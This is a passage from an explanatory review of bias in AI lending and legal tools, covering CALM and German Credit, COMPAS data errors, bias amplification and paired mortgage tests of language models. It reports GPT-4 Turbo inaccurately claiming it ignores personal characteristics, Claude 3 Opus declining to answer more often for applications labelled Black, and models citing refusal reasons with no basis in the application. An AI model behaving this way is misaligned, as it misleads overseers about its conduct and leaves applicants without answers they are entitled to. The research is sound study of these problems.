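Feng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Empowering Many, Biasing a Few*, turned datasets like this one into training text for CALM, a language model for assessing credit and other financial risks. For German Credit, they wrote each borrower's record as a series of short statements, such as "The purpose is car (new)", and paired it with a question and the correct answer, "good" or "bad". They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, on examples from six datasets:

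| Dataset | Task | Training examples before resampling |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Credit scoring | 700 |
| Australia | Credit scoring | 483 |
| Credit Card Fraud | Fraud detection | 7,974 |
| ccFraud | Fraud detection | 7,340 |
| Taiwan Economic Journal | Predicting bankruptcy | 4,773 |
| Travel Insurance | Assessing claims | 8,865 |

Only 4% of these examples are about credit scoring. The share fell further when the researchers resampled rare cases, such as frauds, to reach a total of about 45,000. The Australian set also replaces its variable names and values with meaningless symbols, so German Credit was the only credit-scoring data that CALM could learn from in words.

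CALM showed its largest bias on the German Credit dataset. Among borrowers who had repaid, it rated those labelled as foreign workers "good" 25 percentage points less often than the rest. Feng and colleagues blame the training data, in which people labelled as foreign workers had good outcomes only 0.75 times as often as others. GPT-4, which they had not fine-tuned, rated repaying borrowers with that label "good" 29 points more often than the rest. On the fraud and insurance data, where outcomes were more balanced between groups, CALM's gaps on the same measure were below one point.

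The reversed code makes it harder to treat this result as an example of a model learning bias from its data. Feng and colleagues cite the uncorrected release, which UCI Machine Learning Repository still hosts. If they used its labels, most of the people described to CALM as foreign workers were German, and the real foreign workers had repaid more often than the Germans. CALM would then have learned a real pattern with the labels swapped, and might rate actual foreign workers lower because of a clerical error. The size of the gap is also very uncertain, because the test set had 300 borrowers and a group that makes up less than 5% of the data would supply only about 15 of them. CALM's 12-point gap against women on the same data is even harder to interpret, because the data doesn't reliably record which borrowers are women.

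CALM is a research model that performs poorly on this task. It classified 56.5% of the German test cases correctly, while labeling every borrower "good" would be correct about 70% of the time. It is weak evidence of how lenders' own models behave, but it shows how a mistake in an old code table can end up in a language model's training text.

### What published judgments leave out

Court records are also missing many outcomes. Language models learn law largely from published judgments, which cover a small and unusual share of disputes. Most civil cases settle before a judge rules on them, and most US criminal convictions follow a guilty plea. Many lower courts give short or oral decisions that never reach a public database, and even appeal courts leave some rulings out of the official reports.

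Published judgments leave out cases that settle, which can distort what a model learns about who usually wins. Suppose 100 employees sue for unfair dismissal. Their employers settle the 70 cases they expect to lose and fight the other 30, of which the employees win six. The published judgments show employees winning 20% of the time, although 76 of the 100 won or received a settlement. A model trained on those judgments might tell the next employee that such claims usually fail, or tell a judge that her claim is weaker than it is.

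The Caselaw Access Project, one of the largest collections of judgments in training corpora, holds nearly 40 million pages of US state and federal decisions from about 365 years. Harvard Law School's library scanned them from its printed law reports. Because the collection reproduces officially published volumes, it lacks most trial-court decisions and the parties' filings. The Common Pile, an openly licensed corpus, combines it with about 900,000 cases from CourtListener, a free online archive. MultiLegalPile, released in 2023, is broader, with 689 gigabytes of judgments, statutes, contracts and other legal text in 24 languages. But it covers only 17 jurisdictions, so it omits most of the world's legal systems.

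Collections of court records that span a long period include outdated law. American judgments from before the Civil War treat enslaved people as property, and many from the nineteenth century apply rules that prevented married women from making contracts. A model may need some of these texts to learn how the law changed, but unless developers remove or reweight them, pre-training penalises a wrong prediction about a sentence from 1850 as heavily as one about a sentence from 2020.

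Prejudice in recent judgments can be harder to spot. Judges write their account of the facts after deciding whom to believe. If a judge is quicker to doubt witnesses from one ethnic group, the judgment may present the other side's story as fact, and a developer who reads it has no transcript to compare it with. Criminal sentences are easier to compare because they are numbers, but only if the reader knows who received them. Many courts remove names before publication, and the Bulgarian drafting tool in CEPEJ's register relies on anonymised decisions. Anonymisation protects the people involved but makes it difficult to check whether judges treated one group more harshly than another.

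### Why an arrest is a poor measure of a crime

Criminal courts also use structured records, such as lists of past arrests, to predict what a defendant will do if released. These records also have the missing-outcome problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that if a judge keeps someone in jail before trial, nobody can observe what they would have done outside.

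Researchers usually count a released defendant's new arrest as a new crime. Suppose 30 of every 100 people released in each of two districts commit another offence. If police arrest 60% of the offenders in one district and 30% in the other, the records show 18 reoffenders in the first and 9 in the second. A model that predicts these records perfectly will rate people from the first district as twice as likely to reoffend.

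*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes how this affects a defendant's history as well as the outcome. It quotes Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalled that she could learn almost nothing from three past arrests on a Black man's record, since police there arrested Black men "all the time for trivial things", whereas three arrests on a white man's record were a serious warning. A model that gives each arrest the same weight misses this difference. Restricting the data to violent crime doesn't fully solve the problem, because arrest rates for violent offences also vary with the offender's race, according to evidence the paper cites. Courts also worry about defendants who flee, but missed court dates are a misleading measure of this because many people miss a hearing because of work or transport.

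### COMPAS and its data

COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is the best-documented example, though it is not a generative model. It uses a questionnaire and official records to produce a score from 1 to 10, which some US courts consult. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 11,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later arrests. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), which still uses this data as its case study, reports that among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. It also reports that among defendants who were arrested again, COMPAS had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

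Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for both groups. Both sides could be right. Suppose police will arrest 60 of 100 people again in one group and 40 of 100 in another. In each group, a tool flags three-quarters of the people who will be arrested again, and three-quarters of the people it flags are arrested. In the first group it flags 60 people, 15 of them wrongly, which is 37.5% of the 40 who are not arrested again. In the second it flags 40 people, 10 of them wrongly, which is about 17% of the 60 who are not arrested again. When the groups' arrest rates differ, no imperfect tool can equalise all these measures at once.

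Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, calls the data ProPublica published perhaps the most widely used dataset in fairness research, but he also found a serious error in it. To study new arrests within two years, ProPublica should have kept only people it could follow for two years, which meant those scored by 1 April 2014. It applied that cutoff only to people with no new arrest. If police rearrested only one of two defendants scored in December 2014, ProPublica kept that one and dropped the other. The file of 7,214 people included 998 people with new arrests who should have been excluded. Removing them lowers the two-year rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%.

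The mistake hardly changes the error rates behind ProPublica's complaint. It has a larger effect on the share of high-scoring defendants who were later arrested, the kind of measure Northpointe relied on. A model trained on the file would also overestimate the rate of new arrests by about a quarter.

Other problems remain after the cutoff is corrected. Bao and colleagues note that the two-year window includes arrests made after a defendant's case had closed, although judges deciding on pretrial release need to know the risk before trial. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* adds that the data doesn't clearly show who was in jail awaiting trial and lacks several of the factors COMPAS used. Because the outcome is arrest, adjusting a model until its error rates match for Black and white defendants equalises its errors in predicting whom the police will arrest, but its errors in predicting who commits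 crimes may still be unequal.

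## How does a model learn a bias from its data, and when does it make it stronger?

A prejudiced forum post or an unfair judgment in the training data changes which words a language model predicts. Pre-training penalises poor predictions, so the model learns which words tend to appear together, including words for groups of people and words used to judge them.

A model that only reproduced the patterns in its training data would copy the bias in them. Bias amplification makes the output more skewed than the data. It can happen when software turns the model's probabilities into a single answer, and it can build up when one model's output becomes training data for the next.

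### Learning from words that appear together

A model can learn social categories from unlabelled text just by being trained to predict the next token. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained a small model this way on only 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and the Brontë sisters. They gave it 665 short prompts, such as "His wife", and looked for parts of its internal activity that responded to 11 themes. The most prominent themes were gender and kinship. Most of the responses were weak, and the study did not test whether the model treated men and women differently.

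Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly a corpus links two words:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here *p*(x) and *p*(y) are the shares of passages that contain each word, and *p*(x, y) is the share that contains both. Suppose 10,000 passages in a million name a certain district and 5,000 contain the word "defaulted". If the two were unrelated, about 50 passages would contain both by chance. If 100 actually do, the ratio is 2 and the PMI is 1. A PMI of 0 means that two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and a negative PMI means they appear together less often than that.

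PMI also measures how much a model lowers its loss by learning the link. "Defaulted" appears in 0.5% of all passages but in 1% of those that name the district. When the word appears in one of those, a model that ignores the district has a loss of −log₂ 0.005, or 7.6 bits. A model that has learned the link has a loss of 6.6 bits, and the one-bit difference is the PMI.

The measure doesn't capture why two words appear together. An article that debunks a rumour about the district's borrowers raises the PMI just as the rumour does. A language model uses far more context than a pair of words, so it can learn to tell the article from the rumour.

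### When the bias appears in training

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Most came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of open models. The tests used pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, adjusted for length.

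The one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's score on CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,677 sentence pairs, rose most sharply during the first 130,000 steps, or about 6.8% of pre-training. The untrained model scored 46%. Its score passed 50% after 3,000 steps and reached 58% after 20,000, about 1% of the way through pre-training. After this early rise, overall scores stayed fairly level, even through post-training.

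The model also got better at predicting text in general over the same period. Across the pre-training checkpoints, the correlation between this skill and the CrowS-Pairs score was 0.90. That correlation alone is weak evidence of a connection, because any two measures that rise early and then level off will be highly correlated.

In a second analysis, Yahia and colleagues tested the connection with the corpus more directly. They calculated PMI from samples of each model's training text, counting words that appeared within 40 words of each other. For the example above, they would compare the PMI of "Italy" and "lazy" with that of "Italy" and "diligent". They checked whether pairs with a stronger stereotyped link in the corpus also produced more stereotyped results from the model, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. They found no such correlation before training. From step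 2,000 onwards it was consistently significant for both OLMo 2 and Pythia, and in the finished models it held for most types of bias.

This is good evidence that the models picked up stereotypes from their corpora. It is not proof, because the researchers did not remove particular word links and retrain the model, and a correlation can be statistically significant but weak. *How far can bias go?* (2024), which traced bias across an entire pre-training corpus, also found that imbalance in the data greatly influenced the model's behaviour, and that the model amplified it. The same change to the data can reduce one type of bias and increase another, as Yahia and colleagues found when they compared 25 data recipes.

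Chance also plays a part. Ten Pythia models differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Their overall scores on CrowS-Pairs were within four percentage points of each other, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19 points. That category has only 72 pairs, so a difference of 14 pairs accounts for the 19-point gap.

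### From sentence pairs to decisions

A bias score on sentence pairs doesn't show how a model would decide a case. The score counts how often the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so a tiny difference counts as much as a huge one. The score also lacks a reliable neutral point. Before any training, the OLMo 2 model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability in only 21% of the pairs about religion. An untrained model can't have learned to favour religious minorities, so this figure must come from accidents such as the wording of the sentences or the model's random starting values.

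A loan file contains much more information than a sentence about Italy, so a model could associate a district with default and still base its answer on the applicant's income and debts. A model could also score exactly 50% on sentence pairs but respond to an applicant's surname in a way that none of the pairs tests.

Yahia and colleagues also tried BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people, which is somewhat closer to a decision. Early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer. The two smaller OLMo 2 models strongly favoured particular answer letters, which can make measured bias look close to zero even in a model with clear bias on sentence pairs. To find out whether an association changes decisions, researchers need to test the model on case files, for example with paired tests.

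### How the choice of answer amplifies bias

Suppose that for a certain kind of loan file, a model gives "deny" a probability of 60% and "approve" 40%, matching how a bank's officers decided such files in the past. Software must then turn those probabilities into one answer. If it samples, which means choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities, the model will deny about 60% of the files, as the officers did.

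Developers often lower a model's temperature setting, which makes likely answers even more likely. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, a 60% chance of denial becomes 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or about 69%. If the software always takes the most likely answer, the model denies every one of these files.

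A model that always gives the most likely answer would match the officers' decisions on 60% of the files, whereas one that samples its answers would match them on only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A developer who picks the most accurate setting will therefore pick the one that amplifies the denial rate most.

The effect on the gap between two groups depends on where their probabilities lie:

| Probability of "deny" for groups A and B | Gap when sampling | Gap at temperature 0.5 | Gap with the likeliest answer |
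|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 10 points | 20 points | 100 points |
| 60% and 70% | 10 points | 15 points | None, as everyone is denied |

Real files vary within each group, so a gap would rarely grow from 10 points to 100. How much it grows depends on how many files are close enough to 50% that a small difference in probability changes the answer.

### Amplification in image models

Amplification is easier to measure in image generators because researchers can count who appears in the training photos and in the output. Many of these generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image is left. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) trained several diffusion models on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. The models had two to six encoding blocks, the stages that compress an image into a more abstract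 description.

| | Share of men |
|---|---|
| Training photos | 41.68% |
| Output with 2 blocks | 40.33% |
| Output with 2 blocks, enlarged | 40.85% |
| Output with 3 blocks | 39.18% |
| Output with 4 blocks | 37.22% |
| Output with 5 blocks | 30.36% |
| Output with 6 blocks | 28.85% |

The enlarged two-block model had almost as many parameters as the six-block one, so size alone doesn't explain the change. Deeper models also overproduced the more common digit when trained on unequal numbers of handwritten sixes and nines.

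Hakemi and colleagues compare the process to a vote among similar training images. A shallow model's output depends on a few of them, while a deeper model blends many, and the majority tends to win. Suppose 60% of the photos show women. If one photo determines each output, 60% of the outputs will show women. If the majority of three photos determines it, the figure rises to 65%, and with 11 photos it rises to 75%. The deeper models' images were also more varied on a standard measure, so a developer who checked only for variety would have seen an improvement.

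Settings chosen after training also affect how biased a model's output is. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) gave the widely used image generator Stable Diffusion the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". They varied the number of steps the generator took to remove noise from each image, and used another AI model to judge whether the result showed a man. With more steps, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, while the share of women fell from 5.1% to 1.3%. The share of men kept rising even after image quality had stopped improving. In smaller models with known training data, some settings made the output less biased than the data and others made it more biased.

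Roos and colleagues don't describe the lawyer result as amplification because they had no reliable figure for the share of men in the comparable training images. They also cite earlier work on Stable Diffusion, where much of the apparent amplification disappeared once researchers accounted for differences between the detailed captions used in training and the short prompts used in tests. If a generator shows a smaller share of women among lawyers than there is in real life, it may be reproducing the proportions in its data. The bias would then come from the photos and captions, though changing the settings might still help.

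### When output becomes training data

A bias can grow with each new model if one model's output is used to train the next. Suppose a model drafts a bank's loan decisions, the officers sign them, and the bank fine-tunes its next model on the signed decisions. If each model runs at a temperature of 0.5, a denial rate of 60% becomes 69% in the first round, 84% in the second and 96% in the third. This assumes that the officers never overrule a draft and that the bank adds no other data.

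If the models sample without lowering the temperature, the rate stays at 60% on average. This fits *Data Feedback Loops*, in which Taori and Hashimoto found that the degree of amplification is closely linked to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. But even then, small groups can disappear by chance. If one document in 1,000 mentions a group and a model generates 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them will mention it. If none do, a successor trained only on those documents would have no data about that group.

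*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) compares such loops to redlining. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a US government agency, made maps that gave low ratings to neighbourhoods where Black and Jewish people lived. The government and banks probably used these maps to decide where to lend. The lack of loans limited Black home ownership and widened the income gap between Black and white families. Those effects could make the same neighbourhoods look like bad risks to later lenders.

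Wyllie and colleagues built chains of image generators, each trained on the previous one's images. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, the minority group's share of the output eventually fell to 0%. On FairFace, another face dataset, the images deteriorated but the balance between groups held. These chains used only generated images, which is an extreme case. The decline was much slower when half the data was real.

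Real data can also become less representative, because people may stop using a model that serves them badly. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk for language models: if a model keeps underserving one group, its developer will collect fewer queries from that group to train on.

### Does bias always grow?

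Experiments with language models have produced mixed results. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. In each of five further rounds, the model generated new biographies and then trained on them. The researchers tested it on real biographies by having it choose between two professions for each, such as nurse and physician. They combined the differences between its success rates for men and women into a gap score.

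When the model continued the openings of real biographies, the gap score rose from 13.18 to 19.38 over the five rounds. When it wrote whole biographies after being given three examples, the score rose to 18.82 in the second round but fell to 13.45 by the fifth. This fall is unlikely to be a real improvement, because the model's overall performance also declined. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dropped from 42% to 25% over the five rounds, about the level of random guessing. It also identified fewer professions correctly, and a model that gets worse for everyone can end up with a smaller gap.

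Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before general ability declines, but the continuation experiment only partly supports this. In the first round, the gap score rose by 2.7 while the MMLU score barely moved. Over the next two rounds, the gap score hardly changed while the MMLU score fell by more than six points. The largest rise in bias came after that.

Comparing the fifth round to the start does not isolate the effect of the generated text, because further training of any kind changes a model. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) therefore trains a second model from the same starting point, for the same length of time, on fresh human text in every round. The difference between the two models then shows that effect.

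In Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification*, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, became more right-leaning with each round of training on its own output about US political news. Three remedies failed to stop this, even when the researchers had controlled the decline in the model's performance. Training a model on its own output may therefore increase its bias even when the quality of its writing holds steady.

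The clearest cases where bias did not grow come from image classifiers. In *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) added generated images to the original data for up to ten generations. On coloured digits, the main bias measures stayed level or improved slightly, even when the original data was biased. On small photos of objects and animals, classifiers trained from scratch ended with smaller gaps between subgroups on two of the three main measures, although some became much less accurate. Classifiers that had already trained on other photos did worse, and more of them became less fair.

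Zhang and colleagues suggest that each generation multiplies the bias of the previous one by a factor *A*. Over five generations, bias grows by 61% if *A* is 1.1 and shrinks by 41% if *A* is 0.9. They propose that *A* is lower for larger classifiers and better generated images, and higher when the generator overproduces common cases. This conjecture fits their mixed results, but they give no way to calculate *A* in advance.

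None of these experiments used loan files or judgments, but one shows how a lender could overlook a feedback loop. Wyllie and colleagues also trained chains of classifiers, each learning from labels assigned by the one before it. On two sets of coloured digits, accuracy fell by 10 to 15% over 40 generations and the gaps between groups grew. But when the researchers scored each classifier against its predecessor's labels instead of the original labels, accuracy appeared close to 100% and fairness nearly perfect. A bank that tests its new model against decisions drafted by the old one could get the same misleading result. It would need a set of decisions that no model had influenced to detect the drift.

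## Do language models treat loan applicants differently by race or sex?

Several language models recommend worse mortgage terms for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical finances. The gap varies a lot between models. In the best-studied model, it is much smaller when a name or city only suggests the applicant's race than when the application states it. There is less evidence on sex, and the best test found no significant difference. All of these results come from paired tests, none of which affected a real person's loan.

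### A thousand mortgage applications in six versions

Bowen and colleagues ran the most detailed test, using 1,000 real applications for 30-year mortgages from the 2022 HMDA data. Because the public records lack credit scores, the researchers gave each application three invented ones (640, 715 and 790) and combined each score with the label "Black" or "White". They sent the resulting 6,000 applications to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from early 2024, and asked it whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to offer, from 3% to 10%. Each application was a short list of facts, including income, debts, loan amount, property value, state and race.

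GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval for 96% of the applications labelled white and 87% of the same applications labelled Black, a gap of 8.5 percentage points before rounding. It also suggested interest rates that were 35 basis points higher for Black applicants on average. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.)

The gaps were larger for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 points and the rate gap was 47 basis points. The approval gap was about 15 points for applicants whose debts were well above average for their income. At a score of 790, the same estimates imply an approval gap of less than three points. One likely reason is that a strong application is far from the approval cutoff, so a small effect from the race label doesn't change the decision.

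Other labels had smaller effects. Compared with an application that gave no race, the label "Hispanic" lowered approval rates by 1.2 percentage points and raised interest rates by 12 basis points, while "White" raised approval rates by 0.8 percentage points and lowered interest rates by 5 basis points. For applicants aged 70, approval rates were 1.6 percentage points lower and interest rates were 17 basis points higher than for applicants aged 30.

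GPT-4 Turbo's description of its own behaviour was inaccurate. When Bowen and colleagues asked whether it would discriminate in evaluating loans, it replied that its responses "do not take into account any personal characteristics of individuals". The gap appeared even though the model's training data probably included the US fair-lending laws.

### What 35 basis points costs

The monthly payment on a fixed-rate mortgage is *Lr* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*), where *L* is the loan, *r* is the monthly interest rate and *n* is the number of payments. For a $300,000 loan over 30 years at 5%, which is close to the average rate in the sample, the payment is $1,610. At 5.35% it is $1,675. The extra $65 a month adds up to about $23,300 over the life of the loan. Many borrowers sell or refinance much sooner, and someone who did so after seven years would have paid about $5,400 extra.

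Bowen and colleagues give a higher figure, $35,700, because their example is a larger loan ($334,000) to a borrower with a credit score of 654, for whom the rate gap is 47 basis points. Both figures are averages, and GPT-4 Turbo could choose rates only in half-point steps, so many pairs must have received the same rate while others differed by half a point or more.

### 120 credit-score points or 52?

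Bowen and colleagues convert the approval gap into credit-score points. GPT-4 Turbo's approval rate rose by 4.3 percentage points for every 61 points of credit score, so a gap of 8.5 percentage points is equivalent to about 120 points of credit score (8.5 / 4.3 × 61). Their draft slides for a January 2026 conference use this figure, but the introduction to the August 2025 version of the paper gives 52.

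Neither figure is a mistake. The 120 is for GPT-4 Turbo and is still in the results of the August 2025 version. The 52 is an average across the models tested, excluding one that approved every application. The figures in that average range from about zero for GPT-4 to 120 for GPT-4 Turbo, so 52 doesn't describe a typical model very well.

The 120-point equivalent also relies on an average over both races, although credit score mattered much more for Black applicants. An extra 61 points of credit score raised approvals by 4.3 percentage points on average, but by only 1.9 for white applicants. Using the figure for white applicants, a white applicant's score would have to fall by about 270 points to match the effect of the label "Black", but the test covered a range of only 150 points. The gap of 8.5 percentage points is therefore the better figure to quote for GPT-4 Turbo. The credit-score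 equivalent for interest rates varies less, at 31 to 34 points depending on which average is used.

### Names, cities and universities

A lender is unlikely to tell a language model an applicant's race, but it may well pass on a name and address, so Bowen and colleagues repeated the test without the race label. In one version, they added names that more than 80% of people in an earlier survey had perceived as Black or as white. Applications with Black names were approved 1.3 percentage points less often, and their interest rates were 10 basis points higher. On the $300,000 loan above, that difference adds about $18 a month, or $6,600 over 30 years.

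In another version, they named the city with the highest or lowest share of Black residents in the applicant's state. Rates were 6 basis points higher for the city with the highest share, but the difference in approvals was not significant. City is a weak clue to race in many states. In Montana, for example, the two cities were Great Falls (1.2% Black) and Bozeman (0.6%).

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, used applicants' universities to signal race. They compared applicants from Howard University, a historically Black institution, with applicants from Brigham Young University, where fewer than 1% of students are Black. When the prompt included full financial details, five open models quoted Howard applicants rates 1 to 16 basis points higher. Nearly all of Brigham Young's students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, so the models may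 have responded to religion as well as race.

Names and cities can suggest things besides race, such as wealth or class. These tests therefore show that the models respond to a proxy for race, but they can't isolate the effect of race itself. They are still a better guide to what a lender might see in practice than the tests that state the applicant's race.

### How much the model matters

Bowen and colleagues ran the version with stated race on eight models that were available in April 2024:

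| Model | Approved, white | Approved, Black | Extra interest for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 47 basis points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 87% | 87% | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96% | 87% | 35 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 24 |

All eight models suggested significantly higher interest rates for Black applicants, but three showed no significant gap in approvals. Two of those three, the Llama models, approved almost everyone, which left little room for a gap. Newer or larger models were not reliably fairer. GPT-4 had no significant approval gap but its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, did, and Claude 3 Opus had a larger gap than the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet.

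Claude 3 Opus also gave a usable answer for almost every application labelled white but only 74% of those labelled Black, even though the researchers tried each one up to ten times. Approval rates don't capture this difference. Some of the model's replies expressed discomfort with making a recommendation when the application mentioned race. In a working system, this difference could leave Black applicants waiting for an answer after white applicants had received theirs.

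The results also changed over time. When Bowen and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 Turbo test three months later, the approval gap had grown from 8.5 to 13.5 points and the rate gap from 35 to 44 basis points. They set the temperature to zero both times, so the model should always have chosen the most likely answer. Raising the temperature to 0.3 made little difference. A lender that tests a commercial model once can't assume the result will still hold a few months later.

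Small changes to the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Cook and Kazinnik gave their five models 197 simulated mortgage applications, first with only a credit score and race, and then with income, debts and other details:

| Model | Extra interest for Black applicants, credit score only | With full details |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 basis points | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 |
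| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 |

Command R favoured Black applicants by almost one percentage point in the short version and white applicants in the long one. The section on later training covers other tests that find no gap or one in the opposite direction. Cook and Kazinnik suggest that extra details narrow the gap because the model relies less on race to guess missing facts. Their figures only partly support this, since the gap widened for Llama 3.1 70B and Command R+.

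Mistral quoted Black applicants rates that were 14 basis points higher when the prompt described it as a white loan officer, and 7 basis points higher when the prompt described it as a Black loan officer.

### Neighbourhoods and the reasons for refusal

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answer changes with the applicant's neighbourhood. They took real 2023 applications from areas with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. For each, they found a mostly white area with a similar income level in the same metropolitan region, then swapped in its neighbourhood details and left the applicant's finances unchanged. They ran the resulting 8,373 pairs, from five states, through four small open models with seven or eight billion parameters.

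Three of the four models refused the minority-area version significantly more often in most comparisons. Averaged over 15 combinations of state and ethnic group, the gap was 12.0 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 8.8 for a version of that model fine-tuned for finance, and 4.1 for Qwen2.5 7B. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of the minority-area versions and 34.0% of the matching white-area versions.

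The fourth model, Mistral 7B, had an average gap of only 0.6 points, but its reasons for refusal differed. Each model had to choose from the nine standard reasons that US lenders report, and Agarwal and colleagues compared the reasons in pairs where the model had refused both versions. For Hispanic areas in New York, Mistral gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the minority-area version and 2.56 for the white-area version. It chose "Other" for 51.3% of the minority-area versions and 7.7% of the white-area versions. "Other" doesn't tell applicants what to fix or dispute, and US rules require lenders to be specific.

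Some of the reasons had no basis in the application. Llama 3.1 8B cited inadequate collateral more often for minority areas in 13 of the 15 combinations, although the loan was the same share of the property's value in both versions. The finance model cited credit history more often for minority areas in seven combinations, although the prompt contained no credit history. The models' reasons overlapped poorly with those the real lenders had given for the same applications, so the models were not simply copying lenders' reasons.

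The 20.6-point gap probably overstates what would happen in ordinary lending. The prompt stated the minority share of the area's population as a percentage, which is a much stronger clue than an address. Real lenders had refused every application in the sample, so most were weak, and Bowen and colleagues found the largest gaps among weak applications. Because the prompt gave no credit score, the models also had less financial information to outweigh the neighbourhood. A small part of the gap may come from possible slight differences in income between the matched areas. The researchers also used the same chat format for all four models instead of the format each had been trained on, which may have affected the results.

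None of these lending tests covers the leading commercial models of 2026. The newest study used small open models, and the commercial models that Bowen and colleagues tested are more than two years old. These results can't show whether a current model has a gap or how large it is.

### Men and women

Bowen and colleagues also labelled applicants as male or female and found no significant difference between the two. GPT-4 Turbo approved women 0.5 percentage points more often and suggested interest rates for them that were half a basis point lower, differences small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

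In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) looked for sex gaps in loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States. They focused mainly on serialisation, which means turning a table row into text that a language model can read. One format keeps the labels, as in "age is 32, sex is female", while another puts the same facts into an ordinary sentence about a 32-year-old woman who wants a loan. They tested several formats on ten open models.

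The format changed both accuracy and the gap between men and women, but no format was best for every model and dataset. In the default format, none of the ten models predicted outcomes as well as logistic regression, a simple statistical method that lenders have used for decades. Many of the models gave nearly everyone the same answer, which brings the gap between men and women close to zero but doesn't make a model useful.

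Some of the larger sex gaps could be due to chance. Among applicants whom the dataset labels as good, approval rates for men and women differed by 17 points for one model on the US data and by 16 points for a finance model on the German data. Azime and colleagues also tested a baseline that guessed at random, and its gaps were 35 and 38 points on the same datasets, even though random guesses don't depend on an applicant's sex. The German figures have a further problem, because the researchers cite the uncorrected German Credit dataset, in which the recorded sex of many borrowers is unreliable.

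Including up to eight sample applications in the prompt made the models more accurate but did not reliably make them fairer, even though the researchers balanced the samples between men and women. Some formats produced gaps of more than 10 points on the Ghanaian data when samples were included.

Sex could also matter when a model guesses at missing financial details. *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a study in which Kriti Mahajan asked GPT-4o to give financial advice to invented people in India and to estimate what each of them owned and earned. The prompts gave no financial figures. GPT-4o estimated that men had 60.1% more resources than comparable women. This may partly reflect real differences in wealth, and the study did not involve loans. But if a lender's model filled gaps in an applicant's file this way, a woman could look like a worse risk before anyone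 checked her income.

### Does it help to tell a model not to be biased?

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Bowen and colleagues put the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each of their two questions. This eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap at every credit score and reduced the interest rate gap from 35 to 14 basis points. White applicants' approval rate stayed about the same, and their interest rates fell slightly.

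A second instruction, to comply with fair-lending law, worked less well. It removed about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest rate gap, but part of the improvement came from treating white applicants worse. Their approval rate fell by 4.2 points, while Black applicants' rose by 1.9. Interest rates rose by 18 basis points for white applicants and 7.5 for Black applicants, an increase that a lender looking only at the gap would miss.

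Agarwal and colleagues tried three instructions and found no consistent benefit. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model refused the minority-area version:

| Instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Open Finance 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Comply with fair-lending law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
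| Act as a fair-lending examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

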